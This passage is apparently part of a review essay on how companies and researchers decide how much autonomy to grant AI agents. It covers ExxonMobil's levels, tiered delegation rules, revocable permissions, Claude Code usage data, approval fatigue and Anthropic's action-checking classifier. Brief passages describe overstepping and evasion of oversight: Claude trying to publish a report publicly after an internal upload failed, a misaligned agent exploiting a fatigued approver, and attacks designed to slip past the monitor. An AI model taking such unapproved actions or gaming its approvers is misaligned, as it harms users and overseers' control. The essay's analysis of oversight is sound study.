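Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which limits the level at which it may operate, so a C4 agent may operate at A4 at most. They then use the company's existing questionnaires for other AI projects to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They consider the possible harm, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level, and an agent that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to operate at A1 to A3.

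At every level, the company should grant only as much autonomy as it is prepared to answer for. The likely cause of a failure also changes as autonomy rises. At A3, a supervisor may have missed a bad action, while at A4 the people who set the goal or the limits are more likely to have made the mistake.

ExxonMobil has applied the framework to two working systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent splits each request among four specialised agents, which locate the gap, read the logs to find the cause and start a repair job. Each specialised agent is C3, but together they can plan and complete the whole repair, so reviewers rated the system C4.

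The company runs it at A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt data that depends on it, lower data quality unnoticed, or waste computing time. Reviewers were willing to let the agent act at all because people can compare its output with the true data and reverse its repairs. They also thought A2 was a reasonable choice, with staff carrying out the repairs themselves.

The second system advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 free-text field reports a year. It searches databases, reads technical drawings and calculates the size of equipment a well needs. Reviewers rated it C3 but run it at A2, so it gives advice and engineers make every consequential decision. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source of truth, and the wrong equipment is hard to remove once it has been installed deep in a well. Interpreting the reports also takes experience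 that the system lacks.

These decisions are sensible, but the safeguards are weaker than they look. The company can reverse a bad data repair only if somebody notices it, and one stated danger is that nobody will. Zheng and colleagues argue that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation from the oil-field adviser, but they restricted the system partly because its output is hard to verify, which also makes it harder for an engineer to review. If the adviser misread 1% of the reports and engineers caught 80% of the mistakes, 40 wrong findings a year would still get through.

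The capability ceiling may also be too strict for the least capable systems. A spam filter is a pattern-recognition program, so the framework would probably rate it C1 and limit it to tasks that a person starts, but spam filters already work unprompted. Feng and colleagues allow for such cases because they don't restrict simple agents to low levels of autonomy.

Zheng and colleagues write that the two deployments "demonstrate the framework's effectiveness in managing risk", but they report no failure rates for either system and no comparison with other levels of autonomy. The deployments do show how reviewers use the framework. The company could get some evidence of effectiveness by running the data-repair system at A2 for some data and A3 for the rest, then counting corrupted records in each group. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation to later work, including measuring how much reviewers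 differ in the levels they assign.

### A record on the same kind of task

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a rule for teams that divide their work between people and AI. The team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, and how much harm an error would do. It also rates the AI's record on that type of task as unproven, emerging, established or mature. The rule doesn't use a general capability rating, so a system that has never done a type of task starts as unproven, however good it is at everything else.

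The ratings determine which of four tiers applies. At Tier 1, the AI only assists a person. At Tier 2, it produces the work and a person reviews all of it before use. At Tier 3, people check a sample of the work afterwards. At Tier 4, the AI works within set limits, with occasional audits. The table shows part of the matrix.

| Task and record | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|
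| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to verify, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Fairly well defined, verifiable with effort, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Unproven record | Tier 1 trial | Tier 1 trial | No AI |

For the retailer, an ordinary small refund is well defined and easy to verify, and a mistake does moderate harm, so the agent could send these refunds without prior approval once its record was mature. An employee would always need to review payments large enough to count as high harm. Claims that depend on a photograph are hard to verify, so the agent could at most assist with them. Setting separate permissions within one job is closer to what the managers need than giving the agent a single level.

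Bara recommends that an agent complete at least three work cycles without a critical error before moving from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five more before Tier 3 and eight more before Tier 4. With two-week cycles, reaching Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can order it. These rules help the team resist pressure to delegate more whenever things seem to be going well.

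However, a cycle measures time, and the amount of evidence depends on how many tasks people check. In Bara's invented example, a software team has AI write five tests of its code per cycle, or 40 over eight cycles. If the team checked a fifth of them, the starting rate Bara suggests for Tier 3, it would examine eight. Finding no failures in those eight can't rule out a failure rate of 31%, yet the agent would have completed the cycles required for promotion. Bara describes the numbers as estimates that still need testing, and advises teams with enough data to set their sampling rates by standard quality-control methods.

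The firm limit on high-harm work protects against failures too rare to appear in any of these records. But the matrix would presumably also require a person to review each IDx-DR result, because the results affect whether someone gets treatment that could save their sight. That would make the program much less useful to clinics that have no specialist, and more patients would go without any exam.

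### Permission that can shrink and recover

An agent's good record can become less relevant even if the agent hasn't made a mistake. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for teams of coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task. It withdraws that autonomy automatically when test results or evidence from use get worse, for example after a model upgrade. At the highest level, an agent may release software unattended, but only if people can trace and replay what it did.

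In November, Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, took this further by distinguishing two ways in which evidence can fail. A test result may be invalid, perhaps because it has expired or someone has tampered with it. It may also be valid but no longer apply, because conditions have changed since the test. A piece of evidence e supports permission at time t only if

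Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)

are both true, where X describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. The owner sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. Within that ceiling, software recalculates the agent's permission whenever a relevant change affects the evidence.

Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. When prices begin to swing violently, the agent hasn't changed, but its tests don't cover these conditions. The system might reduce the size of the agent's trades, require a person to approve them, or limit the agent to giving advice. The agent can regain its permission if new evidence supports trading in such markets or the old conditions return.

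The same distinction would help the retailer when forged photographs begin to spread. Its test on 3,000 old requests still accurately records how the agent handled them, but it no longer supports automatic refunds for claims with photographs. The managers could suspend those refunds and let the agent continue handling late deliveries and duplicate charges.

Shajari also covers actions that are already queued when an agent's permission changes. Each change gets a new version number. If the agent queues an order under version 41 and its trading limit then falls, creating version 42, the software rejects the order until it is authorised again. At the retailer, this would stop a $90 refund that the agent queued on Friday if the managers lowered the limit to $50 on Saturday.

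All this depends on somebody noticing the change, so the retailer's software can't narrow the agent's permission in response to forged photographs until somebody realises they are arriving. So far Shajari has tested the approach only on a prototype connected to a simulated broker. The tests checked whether permission shrank and recovered, and whether outdated orders were blocked, in prepared scenarios. Shajari doesn't claim a general guarantee that the approach prevents harm.

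### What users permit in practice

Most people who use coding agents don't follow a framework. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the share of sessions with fully automatic approval roughly doubled as users gained experience. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

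Such interruptions are only weak evidence of good supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of the time they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance. The figures don't show how many harmful actions users caught or missed.

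Anthropic also looked at its models' actions in other companies' software. It found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when there are hundreds of them. Complex work isn't always dangerous, but ExxonMobil and Bara would both want a reason other than convenience for giving an agent more freedom on it.

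Anthropic believes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But this argument relies on average success, and a user who worries about one deleted database has good reason to withhold autonomy even when the average is excellent.

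How much autonomy programmers grant agents depends little on the task. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers in August and September 2026 and asked how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between programmers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%, and neither explained the rest. Each framework described above would base permission mainly on the work and its risks, but these programmers seem to have relied more on personal habit.

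People who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, and they used no more safeguards than others did. Among programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code, so a careful code review would not catch either. The results come from volunteers describing their own behaviour and may not hold for programmers in general.

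### When approval becomes routine

Several of these rules rely on a person to approve actions or review results, but people who approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Feng and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem at level 4, and say a misaligned agent might exploit a bored user to get approval for something dangerous.

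The best evidence comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company paid 1,053 testers to work with the coding agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

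If the retailer's employees were no better, and the agent proposed 100 wrong refunds a month, they would stop about 14 of them. The other 86 would go out with a person's approval and be recorded as successes, so a long run of approvals could make the agent look ready to work alone when nobody had really checked it.

Refund clerks may well do better than the testers, who were interrupted during other work and had no data of their own to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was introducing an alternative to manual approval. But a company that relies on human approval should measure how many errors its own staff catch.

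Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. When the reviews are ordered by reviewer experience, the approval rate rises from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

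Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, particularly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code would produce much the same pattern, since good changes deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. Reviewers' experience predicted approval better than the date did, which supports habit as the explanation but doesn't rule out better code.

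Anthropic has replaced most approvals with a program that checks each action. In the experiment, this program blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Having a person approve the remaining commands as well would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers caught just six that the program allowed. Since 14 August, the program has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed, but the program stopped it.

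The program still missed 11% of the commands in the experiment and 7% of the attacks that an outside company, Apollo Research, designed to defeat it. Anthropic continues to recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if reviewers see few enough requests to read each one. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of this difference must come from the quality of what they see, since most single commands are harmless. The difference also suggests that people can still say no, and that one question about a plan may get more attention than 50 about its steps.

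Bara would keep human review but test the reviewers. Teams would set aside enough time for checking and do some work without AI to stay able to spot its mistakes. They could also plant known errors. If the retailer added 50 bad refunds to the approval queue and employees caught 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Bara admits that busy teams may drop these practices first, when they need them most. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

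In the survey by Wu and colleagues, more than half of programmers' answers about what would make them grant more autonomy called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes. Firm limits work even when nobody is paying attention. A clerk who has already approved 400 refunds that day may overlook a misplaced decimal point that raises a refund above what the customer paid, but a payment system that caps refunds at that amount will always block it.
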